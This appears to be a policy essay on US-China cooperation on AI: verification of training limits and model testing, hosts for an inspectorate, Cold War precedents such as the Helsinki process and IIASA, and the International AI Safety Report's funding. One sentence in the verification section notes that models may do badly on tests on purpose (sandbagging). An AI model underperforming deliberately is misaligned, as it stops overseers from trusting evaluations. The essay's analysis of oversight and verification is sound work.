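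It matters less that participants repeat their government's official line if everyone expects it. A well-briefed participant can still explain that position in detail and take a question back to the ministry. The organisers can ask speakers to say when they are giving their government's view and when their own. But they cannot make it equally safe for everyone to depart from the official line. A Chinese academic, for example, may risk more than an American one.

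Leaks are a reason to limit what participants share, but banning meetings would do little to stop them, since American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, as Bucknall and colleagues note. The larger danger is sharing safety techniques that also improve a model's performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Organizers would miss this danger if they approved a topic just because its title contained the word "safety".

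False reassurance is harder to prevent, because the experts may be sincere but wrong about their own government. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet doctors visited the United States in 1988 and blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found their account plausible. The anthrax had actually escaped from a biological weapons plant, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

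An AI researcher at a civilian university in China or the United States may know little about secret military programmes. Participants can usefully report what their counterparts believe and what those counterparts' governments might accept. They should not vouch for what those governments are doing unless they have independent evidence. An official who hears such an assurance should ask how the expert knows.

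## Checking that rivals keep their commitments

Soviet doctors gave American scientists a false account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and the scientists had no way to check it themselves. A government that holds back its own AI programme because a rival has promised to do the same needs *verification*, a way to check that the rival is keeping its promise. How much it can check depends on what the two governments have promised.

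### What a breach would look like

A limit on training would be the easiest promise to check, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, large buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty based on these facts. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on AI much smarter than people. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ basic calculations and requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve any run above 10²². DeepSeek used about three times the proposed maximum to train its V3 model, so the ban would stop companies from repeating training runs they had already completed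 by 2025.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for its proposed limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier research, to check such a limit it helps to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do.

A duty to test models is harder to check, because a breach doesn't change how a data centre looks from outside. A company can skip a test, run it on a weaker version of the model or report only the good results. Some models may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An inspector therefore needs access to the model or a reliable record of the test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that, once training passes a size threshold, a network of AI safety institutes should oversee audits of the model, the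 company's information security and its management.

Neither great power is ready to supply such auditors. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing body has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no single specialised body of this kind. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public and give no outside evaluator a continuing role during training. Sharing test methods, as Bessent has proposed, would help, but it would not show whether a company had used them.

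A ban on some military use of AI is the hardest promise to check. A commander could switch off the requirement for human approval during an attack and switch it on again before an inspector arrived. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates what states could check immediately and after five years of serious effort. In its estimate, rules on computing in data centres would become checkable over that period, but the possibilities for checking AI-enabled weapons would improve only from "very limited" to "limited". Bessent's rule about human involvement in major military action would therefore be difficult to verify even if China confirmed it in writing.

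### Declarations and random inspections

Verification usually starts with a list of what each state has. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would have 120 days to declare every group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would register the location, type and number of the chips and update the register every 90 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations but two years to perform 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore experiment without declaring its chips, but would struggle to train a banned model on them.

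States could start both a register and inspections now. Under the START I treaty of 1991, Washington and Moscow exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. In a data centre, inspectors could count chips and compare serial numbers. They would also need records of the chips' work, because they cannot see what a chip is computing.

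Inspectors do not have to visit every machine. Suppose a state declares 1,000 racks, each a cabinet of linked chips, and 10 of them are doing banned work. Inspectors choose 100 racks at random. The chance that they miss all 10 offenders is

(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35,

so they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they inspect 300 racks, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. Four separate visits to 100 racks each would do slightly better, at almost 99 per cent, provided that the offending racks stay in place and inspectors draw a new sample each time. These figures also assume that inspectors recognise banned work when they find it and that the operator cannot stop it before they arrive.

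Inspections of declared racks cannot detect undeclared sites. If a state declares 1,000 clean racks and runs another 50 in a secret building, inspectors can examine every declared rack without finding the breach. A government that put the chance of a secret site at 20 per cent before the inspection has no reason to lower that estimate afterwards.

Inspections of declared activities can miss secret ones, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the search for hidden data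 centres as a separate task from checking declared ones.

### Instruments on chips, cables and power lines

The most precise record of what a chip has done would come from the chip itself. Some AI chips already have security features that could help to certify which program is running, but a state that relies on them has to trust the manufacturer. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China could not rule out a hidden weakness in an Nvidia chip, nor could the United States in a Huawei chip. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that features able to resist skilled state hackers would take two to five years to develop, and say they know of no significant progress since.

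Separate devices avoid some of this distrust because both governments can help to build and examine them. A *network tap* intercepts the data that chips send one another, so analysts can compare the traffic with the declared work. Power meters can show whether a data centre is using much more electricity than its declared jobs need, in which case it may be running something else. Inspectors could also repeat a random part of a declared training run on trusted machines to see whether they get the same result.

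Researchers disagree about how soon such devices could work. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install some of them after only several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, expect that states could get around the technical methods until research advances substantially. Baker and colleagues' caution seems wiser for a treaty between the United States and China, because each side's best hackers would have a reason to attack the equipment.

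### Testing a model without exposing it

Governments may want to test a rival's model without either side handing over secrets. A model's *weights* are the numbers that developers adjust during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Harack and colleagues describe a way to keep them private:

1. As the company trains or runs its model, equipment in its data centre produces a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code calculated from the data. The code does not reveal the data, but it lets others confirm later that the company has not changed them.
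2. The company sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both governments have inspected and continue to monitor.
3. Computers there compare the data with the commitment and run the rival's tests, whose contents also stay secret.
4. Both governments receive the results, and the centre deletes the data.

Some leading chips, including the H100, already offer *confidential computing*, which lets a program use data that the machine's operator cannot see. The neutral data centre is further from being ready. Harack and colleagues concede that there is no publicly known robust solution to its security problems, and anyone who broke in might find both sides' secrets.

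Human assessors could look at cases that a program cannot settle, but their memories, unlike a program's, cannot be wiped. Harack and colleagues suggest that an assessor might report only whether the company complied, perhaps by raising a flag that both governments can see from outside the building. The assessor might then have to accept a ban of several years on working for any state or leading AI company. Good engineers who would agree to that may be hard to find.

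### Witnesses and intelligence services

People can reveal a site that no inspector knows about. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87 per cent if the project has 200 people, but 18 per cent if it has 20. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which real employees do not, and a government can choose loyal employees or threaten their families. A whistleblower programme would need a channel that the accused government cannot monitor, and probably a safe country for witnesses to move to.

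Inspectors could also interview researchers and look for contradictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough to track. Such monitoring would be intrusive, since a researcher who had changed jobs for private reasons might have to explain the move to foreign officials.

Intelligence agencies can search for a rival's data centres without its permission, using satellites, intercepted messages and agents. Scher and colleagues think that agencies would easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. An agency may refuse to explain how it found a site, which leaves other members of a treaty to decide whether to believe the accusation.

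| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Where declared chips are | States could start now | Leaves out whatever a state hides |
| Site inspections | Whether the register is accurate | States could start now | Counting chips does not show their use |
| Features inside chips | Which programs ran | Some exist; stronger ones need years of work | Rivals distrust the manufacturer |
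| Network taps and power sensors | Whether declared work explains the chips' activity | Need research and trials | Skilled states may fool them |
| Neutral data centre | Whether a model meets the rules | Needs research and construction | Holds both sides' secrets |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false records | States could start now | Loyal or frightened staff stay silent |
| National intelligence | Large hidden sites | Available now | Evidence is hard to share |

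A treaty could combine these methods so that a country would have to defeat several at once to cheat undetected. If it faked its power readings, for example, a technician could still report the violation.

### Spying, better algorithms and weapons software

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to the country's military communications. A register of sites can also help an attacker choose targets. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips at known sites because other states could disable the chips more easily if their owner broke the treaty. A government that has to list its own sites may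 consider that a reason to refuse.

The country that leads in AI has more secrets to lose. Trump said in September that the United States was well ahead of China and that he was "not looking to open it up", CBS News reported. Private testing in a neutral centre would partly address this concern, if engineers can make the centre secure. Governments can also build new AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, as Harack and colleagues advise, so that later inspections reveal less.

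Progress in algorithms is a more lasting problem. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take about 370 in three years and 14 in six, even if chips get no faster. Intelligence agencies could probably find such a project at today's size, but they would probably miss it as it shrank, and it would eventually fall below the draft treaty's threshold of 16 chips.

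Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes frontier training more efficient, although they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. The head of the treaty's technical body could also change the thresholds immediately, for 30 days, if delay posed a security risk. Lower thresholds would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection. These measures might keep a training limit useful for some years, but a treaty with permanently fixed thresholds would soon fail.

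A state might also split a large training run across many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume this will become practical, and conclude that inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Treaty members could make hidden sites harder to supply by tracking each new chip from the factory to its declared data centre. Tracking works better for future chips than for those already sold, which investigators would have to trace through sales records, customs files and witnesses.

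No equally good method exists for weapons software, because inspectors cannot see a change in it from outside. Harack and colleagues propose putting some military computers in sealed shipping containers, though they call the idea highly speculative. Engineers from both countries would inspect a container, and its owner would then move it to a secret location. The container would keep sending proof that nobody had opened it and that its computers were following the rules. However, a rival might locate it by setting off an electromagnetic pulse and timing the effect on those signals.

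A more practical approach might be to check how armed forces develop AI in large data centres, without inspecting the finished weapons. These checks would not show whether an officer had approved a particular strike.

### What the host of a checking body owes it

Two governments can inspect each other without a permanent organisation, as Washington and Moscow did under START I. An organisation becomes more useful when three or more states take part. The institution that Finland and Norway have suggested would need a host country, as would a neutral data centre. A host has to give up some control over what happens on its territory, usually through a *headquarters agreement*, a treaty between the host and the organisation.

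The agreement would normally give the body immunities, so the host's police could not enter the premises or seize files without permission, and its courts could not try inspectors for their official work. The host would also have to protect the building from intruders, including spies from allied countries. A data centre would need a reliable power supply and the right to communicate without the host listening in.

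Nationals of every member country would need access, even if their government was in a dispute with the host. In 1988, the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva, but a data centre cannot easily be moved for inspectors who are refused entry.

An AI verification body would need freedom from export controls more than most international bodies do, because it would have to import advanced chips, send out test equipment and let Chinese and American engineers study the same hardware. A host could exempt the body from its own controls but not from American ones, so Washington would have to grant a standing exemption as well. A host that signed the San Francisco Declaration might face another difficulty. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng,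 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to protect "knowledge" as well as equipment. The headquarters agreement should therefore state that teaching an inspector how a chip works does not break the host's promises to its partners.

Even a good agreement cannot stop a host country from seizing a data centre by force. Harack and colleagues suggest that each party could keep the ability to wipe the centre's memory, and that having several centres in different countries would prevent any one host from demanding concessions.

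### Pressure in Vienna and The Hague

A neutral host is not essential for an international inspectorate. The IAEA has had its headquarters in Vienna since 1957, two years after Austria declared permanent neutrality, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) opened in 1997 in The Hague, even though the Netherlands belongs to NATO. Russia and China joined both. The Netherlands would still be a more awkward host for an AI inspectorate than for a chemical one, because it limits sales of chip-making equipment to China.

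The Dutch authorities protected the OPCW from an outside attack in April 2018, when they caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside its headquarters and expelled them. The OPCW was then investigating the nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury, which Britain blamed on Russia.

A host can do much less about pressure from the organisation's own members. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which might have complicated its plans for war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back.

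The head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, survived a similar campaign. In March 2003 he told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, which undermined part of the American case for war. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that the United States had intercepted his telephone calls while looking for grounds to remove him. Other governments on the agency's board did not support the American effort, and he won a third term in 2005.

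An AI inspectorate would be more exposed to such pressure if the United States and China paid for it and controlled its council, as Scher and colleagues propose. Under their draft, the council can recall the director-general only by consensus, so neither government could remove an inconvenient one alone. The council also needs consensus to approve a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres.

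Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member used the procedure in the treaty's first quarter-century, partly because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. The United States and China might still prefer an AI agreement that let them veto inspections, but each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services when it trusted the other least.

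## Keeping an arrangement going after the first meeting

The OPCW can go for decades without a challenge inspection and still have inspectors and a headquarters, because its members pay for a permanent organisation. The AI summits have no comparable organisation, so if one host drops out, nobody has a duty to organise the next meeting.

A sponsor can reduce that risk by settling some practical matters before the first meeting ends. Another government has to agree to host the next one. A permanent secretariat, with funding that does not depend on one country's yearly budget, has to keep the records and remind governments what they promised. Producing something regularly, such as an annual report, keeps officials in touch between meetings. Each bloc also has to expect a benefit from the next meeting that it would lose by staying away.

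That last condition may matter most. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which brought the Eastern and Western blocs together from 1973, had no permanent secretariat until the 1990s but survived some of the worst years of the Cold War.

### Finland's offer and the four baskets

In May 1969 Finland offered to host a conference on European security and the talks to prepare for it. The Soviet Union and its allies had just renewed their own call for a conference, mainly to get the West to accept Europe's post-war borders. Western governments suspected propaganda. Finland belonged to neither alliance, set no conditions and invited the United States and Canada along with the Europeans. It then waited more than three years, while West Germany signed treaties with its eastern neighbours and the wartime allies settled their worst disputes over Berlin.

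Ambassadors began preparatory talks near Helsinki in November 1972 and spent over six months on the agenda and the rules. They agreed that states would take part as equals and outside their military alliances, decide by consensus and take turns as chair. The preparatory talks let governments find out whether a conference was worth holding before any minister risked his reputation on it.

Foreign ministers opened the conference in July 1973, diplomats negotiated in Geneva for almost two years, and the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. It was a political declaration, with its subjects grouped into "baskets":

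- security, including respect for existing borders and human rights, and advance notice of large military exercises
- trade, science and the environment
- contacts between people, including family visits, travel and access to information
- the follow-up, starting with a meeting in Belgrade in 1977

The Soviet Union cared most about borders, while Western governments cared most about human rights and contacts between people. Because the conference adopted all the baskets of issues together, neither side could get what it wanted and then leave.

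Neutral and non-aligned states, among them Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, acted as brokers. In 1974 the talks stalled because the Soviet Union wanted the basket on contacts to require respect for each country's laws. Western governments feared this would cancel every promise in it. The neutral states proposed a package that listed each state's right to set its own laws among the general principles and had the basket on contacts only refer back to them. Both blocs accepted it. Under the final text, states must also keep their international obligations when they exercise that right, so the West could argue that domestic law was no excuse.

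### Belgrade and Madrid

The Belgrade meeting ended in March 1978 with almost no agreement, after American delegates had criticised the Soviet human rights record in detail. But the states did agree to meet again in Madrid in November 1980.

By then Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan. In December 1981 Poland's government imposed martial law, and three days later the neutral and non-aligned states presented a complete draft for the Madrid meeting. Western governments refused to continue negotiating as normal. In March 1982 the delegations adjourned for eight months, with a fixed date for their return. The neutral states then revised their draft, and Spain, as host, offered a last compromise. The meeting adopted its final document in September 1983, days after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

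Both blocs had a reason to stay in the talks, because the Soviet Union wanted a conference on military security in Europe and the West wanted further meetings on human rights and human contacts. The Madrid meeting approved all of these and set the next general meeting for Vienna in 1986. At the military conference, in Stockholm, the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military activities on its territory, with no right to refuse them.

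People outside the conference also helped hold governments to its promises. Soviet dissidents formed a group in Moscow in 1976 to report breaches of the Final Act, and the US Congress created a commission to do the same. The Soviet authorities jailed many of the dissidents, but the group's reports gave Western delegates specific cases to raise.

The conference became a permanent organisation, the OSCE, in 1995. It now has a secretariat in Vienna but still decides by consensus. Russia blocked Estonia from chairing it in 2024, and Malta agreed to take over only weeks before the year began. After 2021, members went several years without agreeing on an annual budget.

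The Estonian case shows why a series benefits from having a reserve host. Suppose each host has a 10 per cent chance of dropping out and the series ends if one does. The chance of completing ten more meetings is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With an equally reliable second country on standby each time, the series ends only if both drop out, and the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. The true gain would be smaller, because a quarrel between great powers could deter both hosts at once. The AI summits have this protection up to the Geneva meeting, since the UAE has already agreed to host after Switzerland, but no country has yet agreed to host after the UAE.

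### A research institute near Vienna

Cold War governments also kept a joint research institute running. President Lyndon Johnson proposed one in 1966, and in October 1972 scientific organisations from 12 countries in both blocs founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). Most members were national academies rather than governments, so East Germans could take part even though most Western states did not yet recognise their country. Austria restored a former imperial palace at Laxenburg for the institute and charged it a token rent.

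The United States and the Soviet Union paid equal shares. The first director was American and the first chairman of the council was Soviet. Researchers studied problems both blocs had at home, such as energy supply and pollution, and did not study weapons.

In 1982 the Reagan administration ended US government funding for the institute, and the US National Academy of Sciences withdrew. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, took over the membership with private money. It could do so only because the institute's members were not governments. The institute was also useful to governments. Its model of how air pollution crosses borders helped European states set national limits on sulphur emissions in a 1994 agreement.

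### Which organisations survive

The CSCE and IIASA are famous partly because they lasted, so they are a biased sample. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 organisations that aimed at free trade among their members and were active at some point between 1948 and 2013. Gray counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as their size, distance and similar factors would predict. It was a "zombie" if it was active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if it was inactive. About 52 per cent of the sample were alive, 38 per cent zombies and 10 per cent dead.

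In Gray's study, organisations did better when their staff could act without waiting for member governments and when the secretariat was in a city where skilled people wanted to live. The staff's freedom could be partly a result of success, since governments may give more of it to staff whose work they already value. Gray measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay the US State Department gives its staff there. They received none in Botswana's capital, the seat of one southern African organisation. In Lusaka, the seat of another organisation with many of the same members, the premium rose from 10 to 20 per cent between 1997 and 2007. The number of competing organisations in a region had no clear effect, which is mildly reassuring for a field as crowded as AI.

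The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted deaths in a much larger group of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent office. She treated an organisation as dead if its members had dissolved, merged or replaced it, if its treaty had expired, or if it had been inactive for more than ten years. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had died, at an average age of 23. About half of those 218 died within 20 years of being founded.

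The death rate she found is much higher than Gray's, partly because she counted every organisation that had ended by 2015, over two centuries that included two world wars. Gray recorded the condition of organisations each year, in one field and during a calmer period. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found only 21 deaths among major organisations since 1815, so size and importance seem to offer some protection.

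In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, organisations open to countries worldwide lasted longer than regional ones, and technical and scientific bodies were the least likely to end. Organisations with more members also lasted longer, but successful organisations attract members, so size may not be the cause. Security organisations were the most likely to end without a successor. Her later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, treats outside shocks as a leading reason that organisations end.

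A large membership may help an organisation survive without making it useful. Gray's *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (2026) compares two Caribbean organisations. The larger one, CARICOM, keeps issuing plans that its members often fail to carry out. The Organization of Eastern Caribbean States, with fewer and more similar members, has a monetary union and a secretariat with real powers. By analogy, an AI summit with over 100 countries might last for decades and decide very little. The AI summits have no permanent office and would not count as organisations in either data set, so the rates are only a rough guide to their prospects.

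### The report that came out of Bletchley

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing the AI summits have to a regular product. Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned it in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writers published two short updates in late 2025 because they thought AI was moving too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

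A team of more than 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists comment on the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations, and to senior researchers, companies and campaign groups. The writers decide which comments to accept, and they recommend no policies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition to risks from the most capable models, and dropped subjects such as copyright and environmental damage. They did so partly to avoid repeating the work of the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs.

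Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated experts for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The countries include China, India, Britain, France and Japan, as well as Nigeria and Türkiye, which did not endorse the New Delhi Declaration, but not Russia. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second. Governments that nominate an expert can see and criticise the draft without endorsing the findings, since the panel gives only technical advice.

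The companies that reviewed the draft include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese developer, even though Beijing takes part in the process and Washington has left it. Two senior scientists from Tsinghua University advised the writers, but they can't speak for DeepSeek or Alibaba about the results of those companies' own tests.

The arrangement could survive the American refusal. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that an organization is more likely to die as a larger share of its members leaves, but that when a region's dominant power leaves, the organization can also reform and members can return. The report could follow IIASA's example and invite an American learned society to nominate an expert until the government returns. The writers would have to say plainly that this expert did not represent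 the US government.

Funding is a more immediate weakness, because each new edition of the report seems to depend on a new decision by the British government. Britain's AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, and the British science department pays Mila, a research institute in Montreal, to help deliver the report. The AI Security Institute needed an outside body to recruit and pay the contributors, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025). Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025) lists the contract at £720,000, running from June 2025 to March 2026. The contract covered one edition, and the department had awarded a separate one for the earlier scientific report in August 2024.

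If the 29 countries had shared the cost of that contract equally, each would have paid less than £25,000. Several of them could promise their shares for three years at a time, which would protect the report from a British budget cut and make it harder to dismiss as a British project. The secretariat could stay in London, because moving it would mean losing experienced staff. The report also needs a deputy chair who could take over from Bengio, since its reputation depends heavily on him.

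### Signs of decline and how to check them

An arrangement's decline usually shows in routine details before anyone announces it. Gray noticed that members of dying organisations stop paying their dues and send fewer and less important delegates. The table adds other signs that an official can check in public documents, each with a harmless explanation to rule out.

| Sign | How to check it | Possible harmless explanation |
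|---|---|---|
| Lower-ranking delegations | Compare the rank of each country's lead delegate with the last meeting | The host invited ministers instead of leaders, as Switzerland has |
| Fewer endorsements | Compare the lists name by name, and divide the total by the number of states attending | Some governments sign weeks later |
| Vaguer texts | Count the promises that say who will do what, and by when | The details are in a separate document |
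| No next host | Look for a public offer with a date and a budget before the meeting closes | A cabinet or parliament still has to approve it |
| Unpaid budgets | Compare pledges with money received, and count vacant posts | Donors have different financial years |

A rising number of endorsements can hide falling support. REAIM's endorsements rose from 57 to 61 between its first two summits, but the share of attending states that endorsed fell from about 71 to 64 per cent. That fall was an early warning of the drop to about 53 per cent at the third summit.

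The test for vague texts works best on individual sentences. Anyone can later check "Each company will publish a safety framework before the next summit" because it names an actor, a task and a deadline, unlike "Participants recognise the importance of safety". An official who counts the checkable promises after every summit will have a record that does not depend on how the host describes the result.

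Gray advises comparing both the meetings and the output of each body with its own past record. If both hold steady, the body is alive. If meetings continue while output falls, it may be stagnating or preparing for a change. The European organisation that managed American aid after the Second World War lost its purpose in the 1950s, but its members kept meeting and turned it into the OECD in 1961. The AI summits have also continued regularly while their texts have weakened, but four summits are too few to show whether they are stagnating or changing.

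More staff can help if governments want results and the secretariat cannot keep up, but they will only produce more papers if the main governments do not want an agreement. The American declaration on military AI had the second problem, since its meetings stopped when the administration changed. Its sponsors could have left a small group to maintain the records and contacts so that a later administration would not have to start again.

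### Where the Cold War comparison fails

Companies have to carry out much of what governments promise at an AI summit, whereas the governments that signed the Final Act commanded the armies and border guards whose conduct it covered. Delegates at a follow-up meeting therefore have to question developers as well as ministers, and a company can change its owner or policy between meetings. Much of the evidence on frontier models also belongs to the companies that built them, while IIASA's researchers could measure pollution themselves.

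AI also changes faster than tanks and missiles, which changed fairly little during the 34 months of the Madrid meeting. Bengio and colleagues reported that in one year, the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a person under 10 minutes to those that take about half an hour. If that threefold yearly growth continued throughout a meeting as long as Madrid's, agents would be able to complete tasks that take a person more than 11 hours by the end, and the delegates' final text could cover systems no longer in use.

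An eight-month adjournment would be much riskier for the same reason. AI talks could still suspend their political sessions during a crisis, as long as technical staff kept sharing incident reports and updating the tests. Governments would have to authorise that work in advance, since they are unlikely to agree on it after a quarrel has begun.

The neutral states of the 1970s were also easier to identify. Austria and Finland stood outside both military alliances, while many of today's hosts belong to American supply-chain groups, and some governments have also joined Chinese initiatives. No established group of countries yet drafts compromises between the United States and China on AI, as the neutral and non-aligned states did between the two blocs in Geneva and Madrid. Switzerland has experience from both meetings, but to do the same for AI it would need partners that China trusts and a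 text that both powers wanted enough to keep returning to the talks.
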